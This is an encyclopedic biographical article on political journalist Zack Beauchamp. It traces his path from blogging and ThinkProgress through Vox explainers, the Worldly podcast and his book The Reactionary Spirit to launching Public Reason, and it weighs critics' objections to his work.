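# Zack Beauchamp: A Career from ThinkProgress to Vox to Public Reason

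## Education, early blogging and ThinkProgress

Zack Beauchamp is an American political journalist who writes about democracy, the political right and the ideas behind both. He started out in blogging, then became a reporter and later a section editor at the progressive news site ThinkProgress. He spent more than a decade at Vox, where he covered foreign affairs, American conservatism and threats to democracy. He has since left Vox, and on 9 November 2026 he launched Public Reason, an independent publication on the newsletter platform Substack. In *Introducing Public Reason*, Beauchamp (2026) wrote that its purpose is to cover political ideas "with the depth and seriousness they deserve."

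Beauchamp studied philosophy and political science at Brown University and then took an MSc in international relations at the London School of Economics. Truthout's author page, *Zack Beauchamp*, lists two separate B.A.s from Brown, while the film festival Mountainfilm's guest page, *Zack Beauchamp*, lists a single bachelor's in both subjects. No reliable source gives the year of either the Brown or the LSE award. The student newspaper's page on him, The Brown Daily Herald's *Zack Beauchamp*, adds "'10" to his name, which indicates the class of 2010 but doesn't confirm when he graduated. That page includes two columns he wrote about the politics of 2008, one of them on California's vote against gay marriage. In the other, "How Obama Americanized liberalism," he complained that the frenzy over Sarah Palin had obscured an important part of Barack Obama's convention speech.

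### Policy blogging and The Dish

Policy blogging was a common way into Washington journalism around 2010. Bloggers wrote frequently about politics and policy. A typical post linked to someone else's claim, brought in a chart or an academic paper, and took a side, and other bloggers answered in the same way. Much of the form came from Tapped, the blog of the liberal magazine The American Prospect. Lichterman (2014), at the media-news site Nieman Lab, quoted Ezra Klein, who got his start at Tapped, as saying its young writers had found that health-care policy could draw readers, charts did well online, a post could be a single link, and writers could be chatty without losing authority. Klein also thought that blogs gained at least as much from diligent reporting as magazine articles did.

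Explanatory journalism, which aims to give readers the background they need to understand the news, came out of the same circle. Two of Vox's three founders were Tapped alumni, and the site made it its founding approach. Explainers differ from blog posts mostly in assuming that the reader hasn't already been following the argument. A skeptical 2025 article in The Nation about a newer liberal outlet classed explainers as "translating insider policy shop-talk and wonk-speak for the lay public."

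Before ThinkProgress, Beauchamp contributed to The Dish, one of the first political blogs. Andrew Sullivan, who calls himself a conservative but championed Obama, started it in 2000 and wrote it alone for six years. According to The Dish's *About Us* page, Sullivan took the blog to Time's website in 2006, then to The Atlantic's, and in 2011 to The Daily Beast, Newsweek's partner site. There it became a round-the-clock mix of links to other people's writing, readers' letters and Sullivan's commentary. In Harvard Magazine's *Profile of Andrew Sullivan, blogger supreme* (2011), Sullivan said it had twice as many readers as The New Republic.

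Sullivan and his team left The Daily Beast to go independent in February 2013. Beauchamp's biographies place his contributions at "Newsweek/Daily Beast," so he presumably made them between 2011 and the start of 2013. The biographies also list articles for Foreign Policy and the Jewish magazine Tablet, but give no titles or dates.

### ThinkProgress

Judd Legum, a lawyer, founded ThinkProgress in 2005 as a project of the Center for American Progress Action Fund, a progressive research and advocacy organization. PolitiFact's *Scott Keyes*, a profile of another ThinkProgress reporter, identifies John Podesta, Bill Clinton's former chief of staff, as the head of the Fund at that time. The Fund paid the costs that advertising did not cover. In the spring of 2014, Legum told Poynter (2014), a journalism institute, that ads supported "a pretty good percentage" of the budget, although the site's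 first ad salesperson had only just started.

Andrew Beaujon, who reported that piece for Poynter, found 32 staffers, most of them young, working in subject teams. Ten people took part in the climate team's meeting, two of them by speakerphone. In March 2014 the site drew 6 million unique visitors and 14 million page views. Legum had moved it away from constant blogging. He considered a day successful if the site published "one thing that will really catch on," rather than 40 posts, and the social media editor helped shape stories from the start. One story, about Chipotle's warning that climate change might force it to stop serving guacamole, was shared more than 46,000 times on Facebook. Legum also wanted to reach readers who did not already agree with the site. He said he avoided the "sugar high" of stories meant to excite partisans, and the site ran a weekly roundup of good conservative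 writing.

Accounts differ on how free the newsroom was from its owner, the Center for American Progress. Zaid Jilani, a former writer, recalled that the center's senior staff called in the national security bloggers in 2011 and berated them for distancing the organization from Obama by opposing the Afghan war. Legum, who was not editor at the time, replied that people complain about stories everywhere and that Jilani's post was still online. Both accounts can be true, because a reprimand from the people who pay for the site is pressure even if the post stays up. Jilani left soon afterwards, partly, he said, because of censorship.

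According to doc.surf, a mirror of the Wikipedia entry, the Action Fund looked for a new publisher for ThinkProgress in 2019 after financial losses but found none, and the site has added nothing since that September.

At ThinkProgress, Beauchamp was a "Reporter/Blogger," apparently a standard title there, since The Nation's *George Zornick* (2011) describes another alumnus as a former "Senior Reporter/Blogger." He also edited TP Ideas, which Hachette Book Group's *Zack Beauchamp*, his publisher's author page, calls a section "devoted to the ideas shaping our political world." The line at the top of Beauchamp's *Public Reason* is nearly the same: "Inside the ideas driving our political world."

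It is unclear when Beauchamp moved from reporting to editing at ThinkProgress. In December 2013 he still identified himself as a reporter and blogger, but he was already calling the researchers John Halpin and Ruy Teixeira "my TP Ideas colleagues." He therefore probably became an editor late in his time there, or edited while he was still reporting.

### The best year in human history

The article with that reference to colleagues is "5 Reasons Why 2013 Was the Best Year in Human History." Two republications name Beauchamp as the author: the Breakthrough Institute's *2013*, which reprints the full article and credits him in a closing note, and *Five Reasons Why 2013 Was the Best Year in Human History*, on the site of the broadcaster Bill Moyers. A blog post from the same month, *2013 the best year in human history* (2013), reported that the article had more than 20,000 Facebook shares.

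Beauchamp claimed that nearly everything that determines how long, happily and freely people live was improving. His five reasons concerned health, poverty, war, violent crime and discrimination. On health, he cited World Health Organization figures showing that deaths of children under five had fallen by almost half between 1990 and 2010, and that life expectancy had risen from 47 in the early 1950s to 70 in 2011. On crime, he agreed with the journalist Kevin Drum, who attributes much of the fall in violence to the removal of lead from gasoline. On discrimination, he cited survey data and changes in the law, noting that no American lived in a state with same-sex marriage at the start of 2003 and that 38 percent would by the end of 2013.

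For poverty, Beauchamp cited a World Bank study that found 721 million fewer people living on under $1.25 a day in 2010 than in 1981. He acknowledged that about 80 percent of the recent decline came from China, and that the number of poor people outside China had risen since 1981. (Both statements can be true only if they cover different periods. If China had accounted for 80 percent of the whole drop since 1981, the number of poor people elsewhere would have fallen too.) He argued on moral grounds that if the point is that fewer people suffer, "it shouldn't matter what nation the less-poor people call home."

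Very little of this evidence is about 2013. Most of the series stop between 2008 and 2012, and Beauchamp reached the headline claim by assuming that the trends had continued. That assumption was reasonable for health and poverty but weaker for war, because by his own account battle deaths rose from 2011 to 2012 with the fighting in Syria, and the 2013 count did not yet exist. He cited researchers at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, who judged the rise too small to change the long-term decline. Their judgment supports the long-term trend but doesn't show that 2013 was the best year on record for war.

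War was also the subject on which Beauchamp engaged most directly with scholarship. He relied on *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), in which the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over the long run, and contrasted it with a new paper by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller. According to the Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?*, Braumoeller accepted that conflict looked less common, but argued that the breakup of empires had left states smaller, weaker and farther apart, and so less able to fight each other. After controlling for this, he found that their readiness to go to war had barely changed in two centuries.

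Beauchamp replied that if deaths per 100,000 people had fallen, Braumoeller's result "doesn't mean very much." He also asked Pinker for a response and added it to the article. Pinker objected that Braumoeller's database counts a skirmish without deaths the same as a major war, that the absolute number of deaths had also fallen, and that controlling for the number of countries was a statistical trick that made a real effect disappear.

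Pinker and Braumoeller were partly measuring different things. Deaths per head is the right measure of how likely a person is to die in a war, and on that question Beauchamp's reply works. Braumoeller was asking how willing states are to fight when they can, which matters more for whether the peace will hold. His question also bears on Beauchamp's claim that war's decline "isn't accidental" but "by design." If states fight less because they are small and far apart, design had less to do with the decline.

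Braumoeller later expanded the case into a book, *Only the Dead*, and told an audience at West Point that there is no long-term decline of war "regardless of how you measure it," according to the Modern War Institute's *MWI Speaker Series Professor Bear Braumoeller War Won't Go Away*. The economist Spagat, reviewing the book, called it the biggest challenge yet to Pinker's side but thought that much of it was aimed at a straw man, a steady decline over centuries. Spagat read Pinker as describing a decline that is jagged, reversible and mostly post-1945. Beauchamp's 2013 summary, "a centuries-long downward slope," was closer to the steady decline that Spagat called a straw man.

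The fullest objection at the time came from the left. Daily Kos' *Don't worry be happy* (2013) agreed that many things were going right but accused Beauchamp of dismissing climate change. He had given it one sentence, saying that runaway warming might reverse the progress but that its effects "will have to be dramatic" to do so. The critic wrote that it would have been more honest to admit that unchecked climate change threatens all of the gains. This is a good objection to the article's forecasts, since Beauchamp offered no evidence about how large the damage might be, but it has less force against a claim about 2013 itself. The critic also disliked the headline as traffic bait, which is a fair description because the article was a numbered list from a newsroom that judged its days by which stories caught on.

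Others agreed that the world had improved but disagreed about why. The Spectator's *Joy to the world* (2013), from the British conservative weekly, also named 2013 the best year in human history. A columnist at the conservative site Townhall, who had discussed the subject with Beauchamp on the video site Bloggingheads.tv, attributed the fall in poverty to free enterprise, "the best anti-poverty measure ever invented." Beauchamp credited government in the title of an essay listed on The Week's *Zack Beauchamp* page, "Humankind is better off than it has ever been — and it's thanks to government." The ThinkProgress article was less one-sided, crediting capitalism and Chinese economic reform along with elected governments, medical research and foreign aid.

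In both the 2013 article and the 2026 essay that launched Public Reason, Beauchamp extends a finding from political science past its data and tells the reader where the evidence stops. In 2013 he cited Halpin and Teixeira on the racial tolerance of young Americans, admitted that he knew of no similar global research, and supposed that it would show much the same. In 2026 he cites books by Nancy Bermeo and Larry Bartels to show that ordinary voters rarely want to get rid of democracy. He notes in *Introducing Public Reason* that their case concerns Europe, but he thinks it applies "pretty well" to countries he knows, including the United States, Israel, Brazil and India.

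The philosophy is easier to see in the freelance columns he wrote for The Week while at ThinkProgress. "Ban the Second Amendment" asks readers to imagine that the amendment did not exist and then to argue for a constitutional right to own a gun, which Beauchamp predicted they would fail to do. The exercise tests whether anyone could justify a law without relying on its age or familiarity. That is close to the principle he now borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, that citizens owe each other a justification of their fundamental laws in terms of values all could reasonably accept. Another column, "The toxic cult of America's national interest," attacks the exaltation of Henry Kissinger. Its title fits the moral premise of Beauchamp's remark about China's poor, that nationality should not decide whose welfare counts.

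Beauchamp later lost his early confidence about where politics was heading. In the ThinkProgress article, he wrote that democracy had "spread around the world like wildfire," and in one of the columns in The Week, he wrote that liberalism was winning around the world. By November 2026 he was writing of a "crisis of democracy." He thought the midterm elections, along with votes abroad, had made a "seemingly exhausted liberalism" competitive again, but he left open whether the recovery would continue.

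## Joining Vox, foreign coverage and the Worldly podcast

Beauchamp moved from ThinkProgress to Vox in the first half of 2014, when the site was new. Ezra Klein, Melissa Bell and Matthew Yglesias founded Vox, according to HuffPost's *Politico's Laura McGann Joins Vox To Lead Political Coverage*. Klein had run Wonkblog, a policy blog at The Washington Post, and left in January 2014 after the paper turned down his proposal for a new site. He took the idea to Vox Media, which already published the technology site The Verge. In *Klein to start new venture with Vox Media*, Roush (2014) quoted him as wanting a site "as good at explaining the world as it is at reporting on it."

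In a launch video that Beaujon (2014) covered for Poynter, Yglesias also said that a digital article can stay online forever, but few people write with that in mind. Vox went live on 6 April 2014 with a staff of about 20. In July it drew 8.2 million unique visitors, more than ThinkProgress had drawn in March.

It is unclear whether Beauchamp was on staff at the launch. The early hires that Poynter reported in February were Brad Plumer, Sarah Kliff and Max Fisher, all from the Post. Beauchamp was still at ThinkProgress in December 2013, and his earliest known Vox article came out on 18 June 2014, ten weeks after the launch. His first title at Vox is also unknown.

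### Card stacks

That first known article, Beauchamp's *16 things about ISIS and Iraq you need to know* (2014), appeared eight days after the jihadist group ISIS, the Islamic State of Iraq and Syria, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul. It was a card stack, the format Vox built for its explainers. A stack was a set of short pages, each making one point or answering one question under its own heading. Readers could start anywhere, and writers of other Vox stories could reuse a card for background. Each stack had one writer responsible for keeping it up to date.

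The opening card explained that ISIS used to be al-Qaeda in Iraq. American troops and allied Sunni militias had defeated that group after 2006 but hadn't destroyed it, and in 2010 the American commander, Ray Odierno, still judged it "fundamentally the same." By 20 August the stack had grown into *17 things about ISIS and Iraq you need to know* (2014), which had 19 cards despite its title. Its headings alone formed a rough argument that Iraq's prime minister was making the problem worse, Syria gave ISIS an important base, and the Iraqi army was much stronger than ISIS "but it's also kind of a mess." One heading described the conflict as a boon to the Kurds but said this might be changing, as ISIS had attacked Iraqi Kurdistan that month.

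On Vox's first full day, people noticed that a card about Ukraine had changed without any apparent acknowledgement. Klein told Beaujon that each stack would get an extra card listing its changes, and senior editor Timothy B. Lee called this a stopgap "until we have tech to do it gracefully."

*The War in Syria Explained* (Beauchamp, 2017) covers who was fighting, why, and how the war had become America's problem. Beauchamp argues that a civil war had turned into a proxy war, which had divided much of the Middle East and drawn in Russia. A blogger's copy dates the update to 7 April 2017, but the text still refers to "four-plus years of fighting." The war was six years old by then, so that passage probably dates from 2015.

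### A history of ISIS

Beauchamp dropped the card format for *ISIS, a history*, a narrative in eleven dated stages. Vox published it six days after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, which killed more than 130 people. He set out to explain why ISIS existed, what it wanted and why it was so violent, and he thought the answer lay in how the group had formed.

The story starts with Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian petty criminal who went to Afghanistan in 1989, became a militant there, and founded his own group ten years later. The group remained minor until the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. The invasion wrecked the Iraqi state, and the Americans then disbanded Saddam Hussein's mostly Sunni army, leaving trained men without work and afraid of life under the Shia majority. Zarqawi's group joined al-Qaeda and bombed Shia mosques, hoping that Shia reprisals would drive Sunnis to support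 it. But from 2006, Sunni tribes rose against it. Beauchamp credited the group's defeat more to this uprising, the Awakening, than to the extra American troops.

He blamed the comeback mostly on Iraqi politics. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki favored the Shia majority and gave army commands to his cronies, and al-Qaeda in Iraq recruited the Sunnis he had alienated. Beauchamp quoted Fred Hof, a former Obama administration adviser on Syria, who called sectarianism in Iraq "the main causal factor." Beauchamp also blamed Syria's civil war, money from private donors in the Gulf, and a year of prison raids that freed about 1,000 inmates. In June 2014 about 800 ISIS fighters beat 30,000 Iraqi troops at Mosul, and the group declared a caliphate, a state that claims the loyalty of all Muslims.

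Beauchamp concluded that the caliphate made ISIS weaker than it looked. A caliph has to hold territory and is supposed to expand it, so the group could no longer rely on hiding among civilians and had to fight conventional battles. In August 2014 it invaded Iraqi Kurdistan, whose forces had been content to stay out of the war, and drew both the Kurds and American bombers into the fighting. Will McCants of the Brookings Institution told Beauchamp that ISIS had since lost about a quarter of its land. On this reading, the Paris attacks were a losing army's way of keeping up an image of victory, though Beauchamp allowed that its leaders might not have planned them. His view of the group's prospects held up, as ISIS lost Mosul in 2017 and its last Syrian territory in 2019.

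The piece relied mostly on expert opinion. Beauchamp interviewed at least five specialists and cited two long features in The Atlantic. Most of the people he quoted were think-tank analysts or former officials, and he drew very little from academic journals. These sources were enough to support the chronology, but they were weaker evidence for claims about motive. He wrote that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, released extremists from prison in 2011 to radicalize his opponents, so that the West would not intervene against him. The releases are a matter of record, but Beauchamp relied on Hof for the intention behind them. Hof had worked for a government that wanted Assad gone, and Beauchamp quoted nobody who doubted that explanation. Beauchamp's 2013 article on war, by contrast, presented two scholars' readings of the evidence side by side.

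### The Gaza bridge

Beauchamp's best-known mistake at Vox came in July 2014, in "11 crucial facts to understand the Israel-Gaza crisis," a background piece on the war that had just begun. In explaining the first fact, that Gaza is separate from the West Bank (the other main Palestinian territory), he wrote that the two are "connected only by a bridge that Israel limits traffic on," but no such bridge exists.

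In *Vox's Motto Should Be 'Explaining The News Incorrectly, Repeatedly'* (2014), the conservative magazine The Federalist quoted the sentence, named Beauchamp as its author and reported that Vox had corrected it. The magazine also reproduced an exchange in which Beauchamp explained that he had misread an article about a hypothetical plan and had been surprised by what he thought it said. The Federalist complained that the correction covered the bridge but not the claim that Israel restricted traffic on it. It argued that nobody with a basic knowledge of the area could have made the mistake, and pointed out that Beauchamp had also written Vox's 26-card explainer on Israel and Palestine.

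The mistake also reflected badly on Vox's editors, who didn't catch it before publication. It did more harm in an explainer than it would have elsewhere, because people who read a primer are the least able to spot an error in it. But it doesn't show that the other ten facts were wrong. The blogger Weintraub (2014), who went through the piece two days after The Federalist did, found it "pretty clear, accurate, unbiased, and useful." He had a caveat about the heading of the same first item, which said that Gaza "used to be part of Egypt." He noted that Egypt controlled Gaza from 1948 to 1967, but that Gaza was never technically part of it.

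The bridge became a standard example in complaints about Vox. Kevin Draper of the sports site Deadspin put it on a list of 46 stories that Vox had got badly wrong. He doubted that writers in their twenties could cover hard news both accurately and at the speed of the internet. Christopher Harper, who teaches journalism at Temple University, repeated the example in a 2015 column for The Washington Times, but made his own error by placing the bridge between Israel and Gaza. Vox did not respond to Harper's request for an interview.

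Other critics thought the problem was bias. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *In Praise of Vox Media, Max Fisher, and Zack Beauchamp* mocked the two writers as Americans with no personal experience of the conflict, and objected to their coverage of why Hamas, the Islamist group that ran Gaza, was firing rockets. In *Four Pinocchios for Vox ‘Explainer’*, the Free Beacon took the first card of the Israel-Palestine stack, headed "What are Israel and Palestine? Why are they fighting?", and printed it with its own corrections inserted. In one it claimed that many Palestinians' ancestors had immigrated in the 1920s and 1930s, and in another it denied that Hamas was a nationalist group. Both are contested readings of history and politics, so Vox could not have settled them with a correction, as it did with the bridge. They still count against the format, because a card that answers such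 a question in a few flat sentences has to choose between rival accounts, and a newcomer may not realize that a choice has been made.

### Worldly

In 2017 Beauchamp began co-hosting *Worldly*, Vox's podcast on international affairs, which came out on Thursdays. His regular co-hosts were Jennifer Williams, the senior foreign editor, and Alex Ward, who covered defense. Yochi Dreazen also hosted in the earlier years. On the show page, Vox promised "the history and context you need to make sense of the moment," which was also the aim of its card stacks. Listeners who reviewed the show liked how little background it assumed and how much the hosts joked with each other, and one singled out "Elsewhere," a segment on stories that most news outlets had neglected.

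Most episodes were roundtables in which the hosts started with one event and moved to its wider context. They mostly interpreted other people's reporting, and the episode notes listed what they had read. For *America is finally leaving Afghanistan*, which Beauchamp, Williams and Ward recorded in spring 2021, the list included President Biden's withdrawal speech, a Georgetown ranking that placed Afghanistan second-worst in the world for women, a BBC report that the Taliban were already claiming victory, and a Wall Street Journal story on the American search for counterterrorism bases in other countries.

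Jen Kirby, Vox's foreign and national security reporter, joined Beauchamp and Williams on the second-to-last episode, "Authoritarians without borders," for a roundtable on two stories from that week. The Fox News host Tucker Carlson had taken his show to Hungary, and the Belarusian sprinter Krystsina Tsimanouskaya had sought asylum during the Tokyo Olympics, afraid of what her government would do after she criticized her coach on social media. The hosts treated these as examples of two ways authoritarian governments can extend their reach abroad, by cultivating sympathetic public figures in other countries or by threatening, kidnapping and even killing dissidents who have left. Beauchamp had done his own reporting on Carlson's trip, and his article is first on the episode's reading list. The list also includes a transcript of Belarusian officials pressuring the sprinter and a report on "transnational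 repression" by the democracy group Freedom House.

The final episode, "The end of the World(ly)," used the show's other format, in which one host interviewed a guest. Beauchamp talked to the economic historian Adam Tooze about *Shutdown*, Tooze's forthcoming book on 2020, and what the pandemic year had revealed about the global economy, the rise of China and the stability of the American-led order. Williams and Beauchamp each recorded a goodbye message, though Williams took no part in the interview. Kirby had done two other interviews alone that summer, with the historian Michael Bustamante on the protests in Cuba and with the basketball player Enes Kanter on repression in Turkey.

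A podcast directory's listing for *Worldly* numbers the Tooze interview 217 and dates it 12 August 2021. Vox gave no reason in the episode notes for ending the podcast, but the most likely one is that the hosts were leaving. Two days before that episode, Ahmed (2021) reported in *Williams departs Vox for Foreign Policy* that Williams would become a deputy editor at that magazine in September, and Ward was already missing from the credits. Vox also closed another podcast, the daily *Vox Quick Hits*, that September, so a wider change in its audio plans may have contributed.

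### From senior reporter to senior correspondent

Beauchamp's later title at Vox is easier to date than his earlier ones. An undated page from the Los Angeles radio station KCRW calls him a senior reporter, and the general description of Worldly calls him a senior writer. It isn't clear which title came first or whether Vox distinguished between them. By spring 2021 the podcast's credits listed him as senior correspondent, although its description still called him a senior writer. He kept the new title for years. The New York radio station WNYC used it in July 2024 and September 2025, and Perry World House, a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, used it for his 2025–2026 fellowship.

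His subject changed more than his title. While Worldly was running, the Rainforest Journalism Fund described his beat as "global politics and ideology," with a focus on the populist right across the West and on how fringe ideologies shape the mainstream. The Perry World House biography lists challenges to democracy in the United States and abroad first.

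## Covering democracy and the political right

Beauchamp's change of subject began with Donald Trump's first victory. On 20 January 2017, the day of the inauguration, Vox published his long essay "White Riot." *Defending Democracy* (Voegeli, 2024), a critical essay in the conservative Claremont Review of Books, quotes the claim in "White Riot" that Trump was "not an accident" but "a harbinger." Beauchamp grouped Trump with far-right nationalist parties around the world and argued that together they threatened the West's recent embrace of equality and tolerance. The change was small for a foreign affairs writer because it treated American politics as one case of an international pattern.

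He also criticized Trump's opponents. In June 2017 he went on WNYC to discuss why some Democrats were so quick to believe Louise Mensch, who was spreading false stories about Trump and Russia. He continued to discuss foreign affairs, including in a November 2023 WNYC conversation about the Gaza war and how Israelis and Palestinians would each see a one-state solution.

### Reporting from Hungary and Israel

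The Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting, a nonprofit that funds journalism, paid for Beauchamp to report from Hungary and Israel on democratic decline there. Hungary was the clearest European example of democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government. The center wrote in its project description that since his 2010 victory, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had packed the courts with pliant judges, shut down media outlets and redrawn electoral districts to give his party a permanent advantage.

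On his June 2018 trip, Beauchamp visited the Serbian side of the border, a stretch of grassland and thickets, and photographed two men, Hashmat and Faiz, outside their living quarters. The border mattered to a story about democracy because Orbán had rallied voters against migrants and the foreigners he accused of sending them.

The trip produced an episode of the Vox podcast Today, Explained in August and then the main article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *It Happened There* (2018). The introduction to the Pulitzer Center's *Meet the Journalist* (2018), a short feature on the project, calls Orbán's system a "soft fascism" with "a democratic veneer." In his book, Beauchamp later kept the idea of a democratic veneer but called the system "competitive authoritarianism," a term from the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way for governments that hold real elections under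 rules that heavily favor the people in power.

Less is known about Beauchamp's reporting on Israel. His publisher's biography mentions the award but gives no dates or titles. Israel and Hungary each have a chapter in the book.

### The anti-liberal moment

In September 2019 Beauchamp turned from covering governments to covering ideas with his essay "The anti-liberal moment." It opens with Carl Schmitt, a legal theorist in Weimar Germany who later joined the Nazis. Schmitt thought liberal institutions were a sham and politics was really a conflict between groups. Beauchamp saw a similar challenge to liberalism emerging in his own time.

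According to Hot Air's *Vox's piece on the 'anti-liberal moment' is missing a few things* (2019), a reply on a conservative site, Beauchamp defined liberalism as democracy, the rule of law, individual rights and equality, not as the politics of the Democratic Party. He called it the "operating system" beneath ordinary disputes between left and right, so the conservatism of the George W. Bush years counted as liberal too.

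In a passage that a reader posted on the discussion site MetaFilter (2019), Beauchamp explained that the right blamed liberalism's social doctrines, especially secularism and individual rights, for dissolving American communities. The left, he wrote, objected to its economic doctrine, arguing that treating the economy as a zone of individual freedom had produced a system of exploitation that made liberal claims to be democratic look absurd.

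Beauchamp thought critics on both sides had found an audience because the status quo had failed to deliver. The site Democracy Chronicles quoted his evidence that, across the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, the top tenth of earners made more than nine times as much as the bottom tenth, and trust in legislatures, courts and civil services was falling. He also pointed to American deaths from alcohol, drug overdoses and suicide. These figures show that liberal countries had serious problems, but not that liberal ideas caused them, which the critics needed to establish.

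Beauchamp complained that liberals were defending themselves badly. The New Republic quoted his line that "liberals have to join the fight" and replied that they already had. It argued that people who stood to gain from liberalism's absence were dismantling it, more than it was falling apart on its own. Hot Air's writer objected instead to Beauchamp's view that the right was the greater threat.

In a February 2020 essay, Beauchamp attempted a defense of his own, arguing that identity politics could save liberalism. He drew on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, author of *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), to explain what critics of identity politics often got wrong. Hot Air disagreed again, but called the question a significant debate and told readers to read the whole piece.

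### Explaining Trump's support

In August 2023, Beauchamp disputed David Brooks's explanation of Trump's popularity. Brooks, a columnist at The New York Times, had described it as a revolt by less educated Americans against an educated elite. Beauchamp replied that this made voters without college degrees look like a single bloc that had gone over to the Republicans. He pointed out that "a majority of Biden's supporters did not have college degrees," mainly because Biden did well among nonwhite voters without them. *Why Is Trump Popular?*, an article in the conservative magazine The American Spectator, quoted the passage and used his point to make a similar case against Brooks.

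Beauchamp himself attributed Trump's support to a cultural backlash against the social changes of the late twentieth century, including the end of segregation, large-scale nonwhite immigration and feminism. The figures on Biden's coalition are good evidence against a simple class theory, because nonwhite workers faced the same economy and mostly voted the other way. But they can't rule out that economic decline made some white voters more receptive to a cultural appeal. Beauchamp returned to the question in September 2024 in *Trump's Biggest Fans Aren't Who You Think*, where he used the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild's book *Stolen Pride* to argue that people were misunderstanding the right's class appeal.

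### The argument of *The Reactionary Spirit*

Beauchamp brought these subjects together in his first book, *The Reactionary Spirit*, which PublicAffairs published on 16 July 2024. His Perry World House profile wrongly puts publication a year later, but he was already discussing the book on the radio on 18 July 2024.

Beauchamp argues that democracy rests on the idea that nobody is inherently better than anyone else, so everyone deserves an equal say in government. Once people without power get a vote, they can use it to challenge the arrangements that kept them down. Democracy therefore tends to unsettle hierarchies of race, wealth, gender, religion and caste.

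Some people attached to those hierarchies will then have to choose whether to accept the change, oppose it by democratic means, or turn against democracy itself. Beauchamp calls the impulse to turn against democracy the reactionary spirit, and he thinks it is always possible in every democracy because every society has hierarchies.

Beauchamp separates this from conservatism. Matthew McManus writes in *A Fundamentally Anti-Democratic Tradition*, a favorable review in Liberal Currents, that Beauchamp credits the democratic right with seeing "virtue in tradition and danger in change" and chides the left-wing theorist Corey Robin for blurring the difference. A party can hold extreme views without being reactionary in Beauchamp's sense. In the July 2024 WNYC interview, *Democracy's 'Shadow'*, he gave the example of France's National Rally, whose policies he disliked but which had just lost an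 election it expected to win and had accepted the result. He contrasted it with Germany's AfD, some of whose members had been involved in a plot to overthrow the government.

Beauchamp then explains why enemies of democracy now claim to support it. He argues that no other system has ever had much legitimacy in America, so opponents of equality had to present their case in democratic terms. After the Second World War, the same became true in much of the world. Schmitt supplied the theory by arguing that a single leader could express the will of a united people better than a quarrelsome parliament could. This allows an autocrat to claim to be more democratic than his opponents.

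In practice the reactionary has to weaken democracy without appearing to, and McManus quotes Beauchamp's account of how this works. A government can pass technical rules that citizens don't notice, divide the population along ethnic or religious lines so that its supporters overlook what it does, or say that it is attacking liberalism, not democracy. In Hungary, technical rules helped Orbán's party win two-thirds of the seats in parliament in both 2014 and 2018 with less than half the vote.

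Beauchamp traces this method to the American South under Jim Crow, the system of segregation that followed Reconstruction. The states kept their constitutions and regular elections but prevented Black citizens, and many poor whites, from voting. He describes them as authoritarian enclaves where voters had no practical way to remove the ruling Democratic Party. The civil rights movement ended that system, but Beauchamp thinks the impulse behind it revived after Barack Obama's election in 2008, which he considers an underrated turning point.

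Beauchamp presents the other three countries as examples of the same pattern with different hierarchies. In Hungary, Orbán campaigned against immigration, LGBT activism and the Jewish philanthropist George Soros. In Israel, part of the right wanted to preserve Jewish control of all the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean. In India, Narendra Modi's Hindu nationalists put Hindus above Muslims and, Beauchamp says, upper castes above lower ones.

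America's role in this is less clear than the book's subtitle, "How America's Most Insidious Political Tradition Swept the World," suggests. When WNYC host Brian Lehrer asked whether the reactionary spirit was an American export, Beauchamp answered "yes and no." He said that each country had its own version and that America had invented the democratic disguise. He added that other governments might have copied the South or reached similar ideas on their own in similar circumstances.

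The evidence for direct American influence is strongest for Hungary, where two American consultants, Arthur Finkelstein and George Birnbaum, helped Orbán turn Soros into an enemy. For Israel, Beauchamp cites Meir Kahane, a far-right rabbi from Brooklyn who formed his politics in opposition to the civil rights movement. The evidence is weak for India. M.S. Golwalkar, the Hindu nationalist writer whom Beauchamp treats as a source of Modi's politics, took Nazi Germany as his model, and the American contribution is mostly later support for Modi as an ally against China. The cases support the claim that similar movements use similar methods better than the claim that those methods spread from the United States.

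Beauchamp ends by explaining how reactionaries lose. Because reactionaries have to praise democracy, their opponents can point out when they violate it, and this can unite people who agree on little else. In Brazil's 2022 election, a center-right candidate backed the left-wing Lula against President Jair Bolsonaro, and Lula won narrowly. In that year's American midterms, Beauchamp said, candidates for governor or secretary of state who had embraced Trump's false claims about the 2020 election lost every competitive race in the key states. He thought their positions on democracy partly explained those defeats.

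### Objections to the book

Kim Phillips-Fein, a historian at Columbia University, found Beauchamp's account of a worldwide politics of reaction persuasive. But in *The Reactionary Bind*, she objected that he makes the reaction seem to arise by itself, out of people's discomfort with change. She wanted more about the activists who recruit and organize, and about the rich donors who may gain from limiting democracy. Beauchamp mentions such donors, including Sheldon Adelson, who funded a free Israeli newspaper that backed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, but she thought he did not develop the point.

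Beauchamp's own material supports her here. If Orbán needed two professional consultants to make Soros a national enemy, resentment of Soros was at least partly manufactured. Beauchamp had already argued in 2023 that economic grievance does not explain Trump's voters. That is a reasonable answer to why people vote as they do, but not to her question about who pays for the campaigns and what they get in return.

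American Affairs' *Democracy's Demons* argued instead that most of what Beauchamp describes is nationalism, not the defense of hierarchy. Its best example was India, where Modi does not come from a high caste and his party has not tried to uphold the caste system, which gets in the way of uniting Hindus. This is a strong objection to Beauchamp's argument about caste, but a weaker one to his argument about religion, because a politics that ranks Hindus above Muslims does defend a hierarchy as Beauchamp uses the word.

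The difficulty is that nearly every nationalism ranks insiders above outsiders. The reviewer noted that democracy needs a line between citizens and foreigners, and that voters who want less immigration also have a democratic claim. Voegeli similarly complained that Beauchamp attributes every doubt about immigration to bigotry. He cited a 2019 Vox article in which Beauchamp discussed a speech by the law professor Amy Wax. Wax had accepted that the policy she favored would keep out more people from poor countries, and so more people with dark skin. Beauchamp wrote, "If all this isn't racism, I have no idea what is."

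Beauchamp's remarks about France partly answer this criticism, because he accepts that a party can oppose immigration and still be democratic. His test is whether the party follows the rules and accepts defeat. But this is a test of conduct, and it doesn't establish whether the motive is hierarchy, nationalism or simple ambition.

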